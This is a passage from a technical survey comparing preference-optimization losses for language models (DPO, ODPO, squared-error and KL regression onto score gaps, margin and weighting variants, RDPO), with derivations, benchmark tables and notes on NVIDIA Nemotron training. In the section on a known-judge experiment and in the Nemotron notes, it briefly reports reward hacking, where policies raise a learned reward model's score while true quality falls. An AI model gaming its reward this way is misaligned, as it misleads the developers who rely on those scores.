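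If the policy generates the responses during training, the squared version with η = 1 has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out, an established policy-gradient method. Regression onto score gaps can therefore differ from this method only in where the responses come from.

As with pairs, all K responses can still become less likely together. Li, Leng and colleagues address this in *Reward Alignment Optimization* by using a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response instead of a target for the gap.

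### An experiment with a known judge

Most comparisons of preference losses train on one source of preferences and test on another, so a low score may reflect a mismatch between the two. Sun and colleagues avoided this by treating an existing reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true judge and using it both to score the training data and to evaluate the results.

The experiments started from Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and a random one became the rejected response. After training, the judge compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model on 1,024 new prompts from the same source and 805 from AlpacaEval.

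The table gives win rates in percent. "Online" means that the policy generated new responses throughout training. The 8B results are averages over three runs, and the 70B results come from single runs.

| Training | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 offline responses | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| KL loss, 2 offline responses | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
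| KL loss, 4 offline responses | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared error, 2 offline responses | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Squared error, 4 offline responses | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| KL loss, 4 online responses | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Squared error, 4 online responses | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| KL loss, 4 online responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |
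| Squared error, 4 online responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |

Offline, the KL loss did no better than DPO, even though its score gaps came from the same judge that evaluated the results. This is less surprising given that Sun and colleagues tuned η over values from 1 to 100. At η = 100, a score gap of just 0.1 becomes a probability of 0.99995, so the KL loss is nearly the same as DPO.

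The squared error did clearly worse. With two responses it is exactly the d-DPO loss, and it trailed DPO by 7 to 10 points. That conflicts with experiments by Gao, Fisch, Zhang and their colleagues, in which d-DPO usually matched or slightly beat DPO. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all these offline runs, while Viano and colleagues got good results from d-DPO only at 10⁻⁷. The labels were also free of noise, and d-DPO had its clearest advantage with noisy labels.

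Doubling the number of responses per prompt made no consistent difference. Fresh responses helped in every comparison, adding 4 to 9 points for the KL loss. Several online 70B runs with the squared error crashed partway through training, while every run with the KL loss remained stable. The KL loss also produced higher rewards while moving the policy away from the reference more slowly.

The quality of the reward model mattered more than any of these choices. In the last two rows of the table, Sun and colleagues assumed that developers could see only the preference labels. They trained a new reward model on those labels and used it to score online responses. The policies barely improved on the starting model and did far worse than DPO trained directly on the same labels. During training, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, a failure known as reward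 hacking. However, they tested the learned reward model only with online training, where the policy can learn to produce responses that the model overrates. They didn't test it on a fixed set of pairs, which is the usual setting for d-DPO.

Repeating the process reduced the benefit of online data. In each round, the latest policy became the new reference policy and, for offline training, generated a new set of pairs. With the 70B model and the KL loss, the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 79.3% to 88.1% and then 92.2% offline, and from 85.5% to 88.0% and then 93.8% online. Most of the initial difference disappeared by the second round, which is useful because developers can generate offline responses in bulk.

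### Flat losses and long training

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion about squared error. They study the curvature of a loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the policy moves away from the optimum. If the loss is nearly flat, a policy can be far from the optimum and still have almost the lowest possible loss.

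Agarwal and colleagues' theorem bounds the KL divergence between the trained policy and a benchmark policy that minimizes the expected loss on every pair. For a given excess loss, the bound is tighter when the curvature is larger and when the data cover the benchmark policy's responses well. The theorem assumes that the policy class includes the benchmark, which is harder to satisfy for squared error on binary labels because preference probabilities must then increase linearly with the reward gap. They acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry curve is more realistic.

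The squared error has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while the curvature of the logistic loss is σ(βh)(1 − σ(βh)), which falls from 0.25 at βh = 0 to 0.0025 at βh = 6 and 0.000006 at βh = 12. DPO keeps increasing the gap, so it moves the policy into the region where the theorem gives the weakest guarantee.

The experiment used Reddit summaries, a 770-million-parameter model, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. DPO and IPO improved at similar rates and peaked after about 2,000 steps. DPO then collapsed, while IPO stayed at its peak. By the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was about 73 nats for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. At β = 0.1, a gap of 73 nats corresponds to a curvature of 0.00066. The likelihoods of both responses fell under both losses, but much less under IPO.

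This experiment used binary labels, so it compares an infinite target with a constant one and doesn't test score gaps. The curvature formula still applies to the KL loss because the soft label drops out of the second derivative. A pair with a target of 1 has a curvature of 0.20 at its optimum, so the loss holds the policy near that target reasonably well. At a target of 12, the loss provides almost no restoring force. The theory therefore predicts trouble mainly for pairs with large score gaps, and mainly in long training runs.

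Differences in training procedure help to reconcile the two experiments. Sun and colleagues trained offline for one pass over the data, about 470 updates, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. This procedure favors a loss that improves quickly, and it hides any later collapse. Agarwal and colleagues kept training well past the peak, long enough for the stability of squared error to show.

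### Use in later models

NVIDIA used reward-aware preference optimization in several more models during 2025. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that went through offline rounds on general prompts and on instruction following, then a round on pairs it had generated itself. A larger reward scale in that last round improved benchmark scores. In earlier trials on 200,000 pairs, the developers compared several rounds of the method with several rounds of DPO and found only marginal differences. Each method produced the best version of one of the two test models.

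*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) covers three models. The smallest, Nano, was trained for two offline rounds on its own responses. The 49-billion-parameter Super went through two iterations of the online version, which raised its score on the chat benchmark Arena Hard from 69.1 to 88.1. Super's training used η = 3 and β = 0.00001, so a score gap of 1 gives a target of 300,000 nats. No policy could approach that in the 500 steps of each iteration, so the short training run, much more than the target, limited how far the model moved. NVIDIA trained the largest model, Ultra, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled response relative to others for the same prompt.

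The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5*, released in July 2025, still lists reward-aware preference optimization for chat, alongside iterative DPO for tool use. A month later, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes GRPO for chat and DPO for tool use. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that using GRPO on many kinds of tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in separate stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback for chat, the latter with a reward model that writes out its reasoning.

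*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) still uses offline preference training, for a model that also handles images and audio. It combines DPO with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad. The labels record only whether an answer was correct, so there is no score gap to match.

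## Requiring larger margins for stronger preferences

Offset methods keep DPO's logistic loss and its winner labels. They use the score gap to set how far apart the policy should place each pair. Amini and colleagues call their version DPO with an offset (ODPO), and its loss for one pair is

```
L_ODPO = −log σ(βh − Δ),   where Δ = α · f(Δr)
```

Here Δr is the winner's score minus the loser's, f is an increasing function, and α scales the offset Δ. A pair counts as well separated only when the implicit reward gap βh exceeds Δ. Setting α to 0 recovers DPO.

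The derivation adds noise to the implicit rewards. Suppose the value a person sees in a response is its implicit reward plus noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. The difference between two such noisy values, R_w − R_l, follows a logistic distribution centered on βh. Therefore

```
P(R_w − R_l > Δ) = σ(βh − Δ)
```

At Δ = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry probability that y_w looks better, and maximizing it gives DPO. ODPO instead maximizes the probability that y_w looks better by at least Δ.

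### A stronger push with no ceiling

ODPO differs from regression because it maximizes the likelihood that the noisy gap is at least Δ, rather than exactly Δ. Maximizing the likelihood of exactly Δ would give the loss −log σ(βh − Δ) − log σ(Δ − βh), up to a constant. That loss is lowest at βh = Δ, the same target as in d-DPO. ODPO has only the first term, which penalizes gaps that are too small but not gaps that are too large.

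The table compares slopes with respect to βh for a pair with Δ = 2 in ODPO and a score gap of 2 in d-DPO.

| Implicit reward gap βh | DPO slope | ODPO slope | d-DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −4 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.018 | −0.12 | +4 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | −0.0025 | +12 |

When βh reaches 2, the d-DPO slope is zero, while the ODPO slope is as large as DPO's at the start of training. The ODPO slope is the DPO slope shifted toward larger h by Δ/β nats, which is 20 nats here if β = 0.1. It never reaches zero, so the best h for a single cleanly labelled pair is still infinite. Fisch and colleagues' argument about DPO's degenerate optima therefore applies to ODPO too. An offset changes how quickly training approaches such a policy, and speeds it up for strongly preferred pairs.

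### Log scaling mostly relaxes DPO

Amini and colleagues chose f = log and α = 1 for their main experiments, which simplifies the loss to log(1 + Δr · e^(−βh)). At the start of training, the slope of this loss with respect to βh is −Δr/(1 + Δr).

| Score gap Δr | Offset Δ | Initial loss | Initial slope | Slope at βh = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.095 | −0.09 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.41 | −0.33 | −0.024 |
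| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.047 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.10 | −0.67 | −0.091 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.95 | −0.86 | −0.23 |

With log scaling, a score gap Δr of 1 gives ordinary DPO. Smaller gaps make the offset negative, so a pair with a gap of 0.1 is treated as well separated before training begins, and its initial gradient is more than 80% smaller than under DPO. As the gap approaches zero, so does the gradient. Late in training, the gradient is nearly proportional to Δr, so log scaling acts like DPO with each pair weighted by its score gap.

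The units of the score determine how many pairs get a positive offset. In the sentiment experiment, a movie review's reward is below 0.5 if a classifier labels it negative and between 1.5 and 2 if it labels it positive. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore always have a negative offset, while two with opposite sentiments have an offset between 0 and 0.69. The largest change in this experiment is that weak preferences count for less, although the method's name suggests an extra demand on strong ones.

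### ODPO's experiments

For the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on movie reviews, sampled two continuations per prompt and labelled the pairs with the classifier. They trained with 14 values of β and sampled twice from each model. They looked at the Pareto front, the points that no other point beats on both reward and KL divergence from the starting model. The table also gives the results at β = 0.5, with reward measured as the average probability of positive sentiment.

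| Preference pairs | DPO: KL / reward | ODPO: KL / reward | ODPO's share of the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 0.76 | 100% |
| 7,500 | 4.13 / 0.83 | 3.09 / 0.87 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 32.3 / 0.86 | 18.7 / 0.89 | 100% |

ODPO achieved higher reward at every dataset size. Its KL divergence was also lower on average, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Going from 7,500 to 10,000 pairs multiplied ODPO's KL divergence by six and added only 0.02 to the reward, as one would expect from a loss that sets no upper limit on the margin.

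The toxicity task used the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity while ODPO cut it almost in half, and every point on the Pareto front came from ODPO. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%. If the reward was the classifier's probability, no reward gap could exceed 1 and no offset could be positive, so ODPO's advantage here would have come entirely from relaxing DPO's objective.

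Only one of the three tasks, summarization, had human scores. Annotators had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, so every offset lay between 0 and 1.79. The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the outputs. ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at sampling temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With only 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% result is clearly different from an even split.

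Two ablations on movie reviews test the choice of offset. Offsets based on the raw score gap, the log of the gap, and the difference between the logs of the two rewards all beat DPO. The log of the gap reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the raw gap reached the same reward at a divergence of about 1. Raw gaps make every offset positive, so the comparison suggests that requiring smaller margins for close pairs helps the policy stay near its starting point. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased both reward and divergence, the usual trade-off.

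All three models were already old when the paper appeared in 2024, and none had been instruction-tuned for general chat. Most of the evidence for offsets on newer models comes from work that uses ODPO's idea as a baseline.

### Margins from comparisons between preferences

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that numerical ratings are a poor source of margins because annotators who agree on the better response can still disagree about the scores. They instead ask the easier question of which of two preferences is stronger, such as A over B or C over D. The two preferences can concern different prompts.

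Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker preference's implicit reward gap as the margin for the stronger one:

```
L_PoP = −log σ(βh_strong − m),   where m = βh_weak, clipped to the range 0 to 10
```

No gradient passes through m, because otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also compute m from a slowly updated copy of the policy, and they clip it because unbounded margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode. This instability arises because the loss has no ceiling on the weaker pair's gap. As that gap grows, so does the margin that the stronger pair has to exceed.

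Two sampling methods produce the comparisons. Random sampling draws two preferences and keeps the stronger for training, so strong preferences appear more often. Iterative sampling makes each preference the stronger one in two comparisons, so weak preferences count as much as strong ones. The baselines include DPO with the raw score gap as a margin, which is ODPO without log scaling, and DPO with the score gap as a weight on the loss.

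The table shows results for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. Win rates are against plain DPO, with the reward model UltraRM as the judge. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the implicit rewards order correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
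| DPO | – | 11.7 | 71.2 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9 | 11.7 | 71.2 |
| Score gap as margin | 61.3 | 12.4 | 71.9 |
| Score gap as weight | 53.7 | 11.0 | 72.1 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 57.8 | 12.3 | 80.0 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 62.4 | 14.2 | 71.1 |

The score-gap margin beat the constant margin by more than 6 points, so varying the margin between pairs matters, as well as having one. But UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the scores, and on AlpacaEval the advantage over DPO is within the error bars. The advantage also depended on the length of training. After a second pass over the data, the score-gap margin's win rate fell to 56.1%, while the constant margin's rose to 57.6% and the weighted loss's to 59.5%.

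Random DPO-PoP did slightly better than the true score gaps when judged by UltraRM and clearly better on AlpacaEval. It trains on twice as many examples, but none of the baselines matched it with a second pass over the data. Its lead was larger with less data. When Chittepu and colleagues trained on 7,500 preferences, random DPO-PoP beat DPO up to 77% of the time, against 60% for the score-gap margin. The 77% required tuning the number of comparisons per preference, and with two the win rate was 71%.

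These comparisons came from UltraFeedback's scores, so they show what ideal annotators could provide. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences in a sample of 5,000. Random DPO-PoP then had a win rate of 62.2%, while the score-gap margin had 56.9%. Their AlpacaEval scores were 11.1 and 10.4, with overlapping error bars.

### Margins from the policy's own gap

Margins can also come from the policy being trained instead of a reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which computes each pair's margin from the policy's current implicit reward gap. The margin rises for pairs the policy already separates widely and falls for pairs with a gap near zero, on the theory that their labels may be wrong.

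At each step, γ-PO picks margins γ_i that minimize

```
average of −log σ(βh_i − γ_i)  +  τ · KL(p ‖ uniform),   where p_i = γ_i / (sum of all margins)
```

The first term favors small margins, most strongly for pairs with small gaps. The second keeps the margins from becoming too unequal. The resulting margin follows an S-shaped curve as the gap grows and stays within a narrow range around its starting value. The policy then trains on −log σ(βh_i − γ_i) with those margins fixed.

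The γ-PO paper presents this as a form of label smoothing, the idea behind cDPO. A lower margin weakens the training signal from a doubtful pair but, unlike cDPO, sets no finite target for h. The formal link to label smoothing is an approximation that requires the change in margin to be much smaller than the implicit reward gap, which is least likely to hold for close pairs.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Reward-model scores determined the best and worst of five responses per prompt, but training did not use the size of the difference between their scores. The table shows the average of two AlpacaEval 2 scores and one Arena-Hard score. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, and applies a constant margin.

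| Model | DPO | DPO with γ-PO | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

γ-PO's gains are consistent and it adds less than 1% to training time, but the results don't show that the benefit comes from suppressing bad labels. On Mistral with SimPO, γ-PO added 2.1 points on the original data, 1.4 points after random flipping of 10% of the labels, and 1.6 points after 20%. If the method worked mainly by discounting wrong labels, its lead should have grown as more labels became wrong. With flipped labels, it also beat the next-best modification of SimPO by less than half a point.

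### Margins from the reference policy

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) arrives at a margin for a different reason. As with IPO, a policy can have a low DPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference policy favored the loser. Even the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized reward can rank a pair wrongly, since its log-odds for the winner equal the reference policy's log-odds plus Δr/β. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, Δr/β averaged 0.20 nats, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. In 45.5% of pairs, the optimal policy would still have favored the loser.

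Their constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds a bonus to the reward objective for giving winners higher probability than losers. Working out the best policy for the new objective produces an offset inside DPO's loss:

```
Δ = γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )
```

The exact formula contains the optimal policy's probabilities, which nobody knows in advance, so Yang and colleagues substitute the reference policy's. The resulting margin is large when the reference policy assigns both responses low probability, and it does not depend on the score gap. Taken literally, the formula gives enormous values, since a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a reciprocal probability of about 10⁶⁰. The value γ = 0.25 in the experiments therefore makes sense only if the probabilities are normalized, for example by averaging per token.

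A second version does include the score gap, but unlike in ODPO, a larger gap gives a smaller extra margin, because the reward already moves the policy further toward the winner. This version requires the policy to favor each winner by at least γ nats, and the extra margin is roughly the part of the required shift that the reward doesn't cover. Suppose the reference policy favors the loser by 8 nats and γ = 1. If the reward is worth a shift of 2 nats, the extra margin is about 7. If the reward is worth 6 nats, it is about 3. To avoid needing a reward model, Yang and colleagues set the score gap to zero in this formula, which gives the largest possible margin. They report no experiments with this version.

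CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard and 26.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.9% and 25.1% for DPO. The difference was much larger when the reference policy was deliberately degraded by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used this way, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval and DPO 17.2%, under a newer judge than in the main comparison. This supports using margins to remedy a bad reference policy, which is a separate problem from accounting for how strongly people prefer one response to another.

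### MADPO: amplify the close pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view from ODPO and γ-PO. High-gap pairs are easy, so training on them mostly breeds overconfidence, while low-gap pairs contain the subtle distinctions that a policy still has to learn. The method, MADPO, trains a reward model on the preference pairs and uses its score gaps to weight DPO's loss:

```
L_MADPO = −w · log σ(βh),   where w = σ(c · Δr) / σ(Δr)
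```

The coefficient c is above 1 for score gaps smaller than a chosen threshold and below 1 for larger ones. According to Rho's analysis, the policy's target becomes c times the score gap. With c = 4, a score gap of 1 becomes a target of 4, which turns a 73% preference into a 98% one.

This result holds on average over many labels for the same pair. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of them agree with the reward model and get a weight of 1.34, and the other 27% get a weight of 0.07. Weighted this way, the labels imply a preference of 98%. With one label per pair, a positive weight can't move the optimum, which is at infinite h, as in DPO and ODPO.

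The weights also show that MADPO filters label noise as well as amplifying close pairs. On a close pair, a label that agrees with the reward model never gets a weight above 2. At the start of training, half of the extra push comes from ignoring labels that contradict the reward model, and that share grows as βh rises.

Damping lowers the targets of easy pairs only slightly. When the label agrees with the reward model, w can't fall below 0.5. When the label contradicts a large score gap, MADPO sets w to 1. Without that cap, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 could get a weight of about 11,000. The same averaging as before gives a target of Δr + log w for a high-gap pair, so damping lowers the target by at most 0.69. A pair with a score gap of 8 still has a target of at least 7.3.

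Rho tested MADPO on about 98,000 pairs of Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries for 1,000 test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The table gives net win rates (wins minus losses, in percentage points) over a range of sampling temperatures.

| Comparison | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| MADPO against DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 |
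| MADPO against IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 |
| MADPO against β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 |
| DPO against the starting model | 42.0 to 44.9 |
| Amplification only, against the starting model | 80.0 to 83.0 |
| Damping only, against the starting model | 48.3 to 52.4 |

β-DPO adjusts β for each batch according to the policy's average gap. Amplification accounts for nearly all of MADPO's gain, as the weights would suggest. The full method beat the amplification-only version by 5.2 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and the two were about equal otherwise.

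The gain over DPO is strikingly large, but it comes from one model and one task, and Rho does not claim that it carries over to others. The gain also depends on the settings. With β fixed at 0.1, MADPO's net win rate against the starting model rose from about 39 to 58.7 as the maximum c rose from 2 to 6, still well below the 80 or more that amplification reached with tuned settings.

### Why the two sides disagree

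Part of the disagreement is about what a small score gap means. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a true gap of 0.2 implies that 45% of labels will favor the worse response. Amini, Sun and their colleagues conclude that a policy should learn little from such a label. Rho agrees that the label is unreliable but trusts the reward model to know which response is slightly better. That trust is reasonable if the reward model has averaged out the noise across many similar pairs, but not if its small gaps are mostly error.

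γ-PO and MADPO also measure different gaps, so "hard" and "easy" refer to different pairs in each. *Less is More* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between reward-model gaps and implicit reward gaps. Some pairs with large implicit gaps had strongly negative reward-model gaps. Even two reward models with similar benchmark results could disagree, so that a pair chosen for its large gap under one looked ambiguous under the other.

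Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two measures. They rate each pair by the distance from the policy's current implicit gap to the reward model's gap. The highest-rated pairs have a large score gap that the policy hasn't learned yet, and training on them worked better than selecting pairs by either gap alone. This keeps ODPO's emphasis on clear preferences and Rho's point that a policy gains little from pairs it has already learned. In d-DPO, the same distance sets the size of the gradient, so these pairs get the largest updates without any selection.

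The two versions of DPO-PoP offer the closest thing to a direct test, since they share a loss and a dataset but give weak preferences different emphasis. Counting weak preferences as much as strong ones raised ranking accuracy by 9 points and lowered the win rate by almost 5. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the policy overfits to noisy weak preferences and gets more of the strong ones wrong. The result favors emphasizing strong preferences when training a model to write good answers.

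MADPO's results don't necessarily contradict this. UltraFeedback's labels come from its scores, so DPO-PoP had no conflicting labels to filter out. The Reddit labels come from people and often conflict with a reward model, so MADPO's gain may come largely from filtering out those conflicts. Rho's ablations don't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of reweighting close pairs. An experiment that kept the filter but left close pairs at their normal weight would do so.

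*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that close pairs destabilize training with preference losses but still help when the model learns to imitate the preferred response. Its method trains on pairs from easy to hard and switches to imitation for the hard ones. Imitation also avoids the "unlearning" of good responses that worried NVIDIA.

The newer *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the strength of a preference from the uncertainty about it. It combines a margin that depends on that strength with a scale that the model learns for each prompt. One version divides the implicit reward gap by the scale before subtracting the margin, and the other divides afterwards. With a margin of 2 and a scale of 3, the first version needs a gap of 6 to meet the margin. The second needs only 2, and a larger scale only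 makes its loss less sensitive to the gap.

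## Combining score gaps with preference labels

Labels and scores sometimes conflict, and most methods fix in advance which one takes priority. d-DPO uses only the score gap, while ODPO always trains toward the labelled winner and uses the score gap only to set how strongly. Viano and colleagues instead treat the label and the score gap as noisy measurements of the same underlying reward, and work out how much weight to give each.

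Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only preference comparisons, however many, can systematically find the model that people would most prefer. Comparisons can't show whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses, and fine-tuning that included these judgments beat comparison-only methods on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

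Scores have their own errors, some of which arise because raters use the scale differently, so one rater's 2 may be another's 1. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also combines comparisons with ratings, but does so to estimate scores more efficiently.

### RDPO: adding the score to the reward

Viano and colleagues call the scores ratings, and their first method is ratings DPO (RDPO). Let u(x, y) be the unknown reward behind the labels and r(x, y) the score. RDPO looks for the policy that does best on both:

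```
maximize   E[ u(x, y)/β + r(x, y)/β₁ ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

The new parameter β₁ controls how much weight the scores get. A small β₁ gives them a large weight, and that weight goes to zero as β₁ goes to infinity.

The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β + r/β₁), and the same steps as in DPO's derivation then give

```
u(x, y_w) − u(x, y_l) = βh − (β/β₁)Δr
```

The Bradley-Terry model says that the labels depend on this difference, so the loss for one pair is

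```
L_RDPO = −log σ( βh − (β/β₁)Δr )
```

This loss has the same form as ODPO's, with the raw score gap as the offset and β/β₁ as its scale, but the justification for the offset is different. In ODPO, the offset is a margin that the designer chooses to require, whereas here it is the part of the policy's shift that the score already accounts for, so the labels only have to account for the rest.

Dividing the offset by β shows that a score gap of Δr shifts the requirement by Δr/β₁ nats, regardless of β. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* instead scales the margin in reward units with its own coefficient, so halving β doubles the shift in nats for a given margin.

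A third method, RIPO, applies the same idea to IPO. Adding the score to IPO's objective moves the target for h from 1/(2β) to 1/(2β) + Δr/β₁. At β = β₁ = 0.1, a score gap of 2 gives a target of 25 nats, of which 5 come from the label and 20 from the score. RIPO therefore closely resembles d-DPO, as Viano and colleagues point out, although they derived it differently.

### Counting the same preference twice

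Suppose many people label the same pair and a fraction p of them prefer y_1. Reversing a label flips the sign of both h and Δr, so the average RDPO loss is

```
−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),   where m = βh − (β/β₁)Δr
```

This is lowest when σ(m) = p. Solving for the implicit reward gap gives

```
βh = logit(p) + (β/β₁)Δr,   where logit(p) = log[ p/(1 − p) ]
```

The policy adds the evidence from the preference labels and the score gap. If 73% of people prefer y_1 but its reward-model score is one point lower than the other response's, the two cancel when β₁ = β, and h stays at zero.

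When the labels and scores agree, combining them counts the same preference twice. If the scores are calibrated, so that σ(Δr) equals the share p of people who prefer y_1, then logit(p) = Δr, and at β₁ = β the optimum becomes βh = 2Δr. A one-point gap, which corresponds to a 73% preference, then produces an implied preference of 88%.

We can also read this as a weaker KL penalty. With calibrated scores, the optimal h is Δr/β + Δr/β₁, which is what the standard objective would give at a penalty of

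```
β′ = ββ₁ / (β + β₁)
```

With β = 0.1, lowering β₁ from 0.1 to 0.025 reduces the effective penalty β′ from 0.05 to 0.02. Trusting the scores more by lowering β₁ therefore also lets the policy move further from the reference, even when the scores add no information beyond the labels.

The general version of the algorithm avoids this by starting from the desired β′. It assigns a share α of the trust to the scores and sets β = β′/(1 − α) and β₁ = β′/α. With equal trust, an effective penalty of 0.1 requires both β and β₁ to be 0.2. The two sources then combine as a weighted average, and the one-point gap gives the correct h = 10. Viano and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in their main experiments and changed only β₁, which changed both the trust in the scores and the effective penalty.

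None of this keeps the best h finite when each pair has only one label, because logit(p) is then infinite. The best h is also infinite in DPO and ODPO.

### ML-RDPO: one likelihood for both sources

The second method, ML-RDPO, uses maximum likelihood. It assumes that the label follows the Bradley-Terry model, that the score gap equals the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise with variance V, and that the two errors are independent for any given pair. Under independence the probabilities multiply, so their negative logarithms add. Replacing the true gap with βh gives

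```
L_ML-RDPO = −log σ(βh) + ( Δr − βh )² / (2V)
```

The first term is the DPO loss. The second is d-DPO's squared error, weighted by how precise the developer believes the scores are. With calibrated scores and repeated labels, both terms reach their minimum at βh = Δr, so agreement between the labels and scores doesn't inflate the gap. With a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but the squared error eventually rises faster, so the optimum is still finite.

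The loss is the sum of a label term and a score term, so a pair that lacks a label or a score can still be used for training with the other term. The labels and scores can also come from different prompts. RDPO puts both quantities inside one sigmoid and so requires both for every pair. If some scores were missing, developers would first have to fit a reward model to the scores they have and use it to predict the missing ones.

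V has a larger effect than is obvious from the formula. The label can raise the optimal βh above the score gap by at most V, which follows from setting the slope to zero. Viano and colleagues chose V = 0.01, so at β = 0.1 the label raises the optimal h by at most 0.1 nats. For a score gap of 2, the initial slope is −200 for the squared error and −0.5 for the label term. In this setting, ML-RDPO is almost the same as d-DPO with a large multiplier.

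### What the bounds guarantee

Both methods come with a bound on regret, the shortfall in KL-regularized reward compared with the best policy. For RDPO, let E_label be the mean squared error in the reward gaps that DPO can guarantee from N labelled pairs, and E_score the mean squared error of the score gaps. Then, with high probability,

```
regret of DPO   ≤  constant × √( C · E_label )
regret of RDPO  ≤  constant × √( C · min(E_label, E_score) )
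```

Here C measures how well the data cover the worst-covered policy in the class. RDPO's guarantee is better than DPO's when the scores are more accurate than what can be learned from the labels, and matches it up to a constant factor when they are less accurate.

The proof shows where this comes from. RDPO's policy is optimal for a blend of two rewards, with weight 1 − α on the one learned from labels and α = β/(β + β₁) on the score. The squared error of the blend is at most

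```
2 · [ (1 − α)² E_label + α² E_score ]
```

The best choice is α = E_label/(E_label + E_score), or equivalently β₁ = β · E_score/E_label. If E_label is 4 and E_score is 1, the score should get 80% of the weight, and the error is at most 1.6.

The guarantee depends on that choice. If a developer keeps α at 0.8 but the scores actually have an error of 25, the same expression is about 32, eight times the error from labels alone. The regret is also measured at the effective penalty β′, which changes with β₁, so the two bounds apply to the same objective only if the developer adjusts β to compensate.

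ML-RDPO's bound, ignoring logarithmic factors in N, is

```
regret ≤ constant × √( C · min( R²·e^R, R² + V ) · log(|Π|/δ) / N )
```

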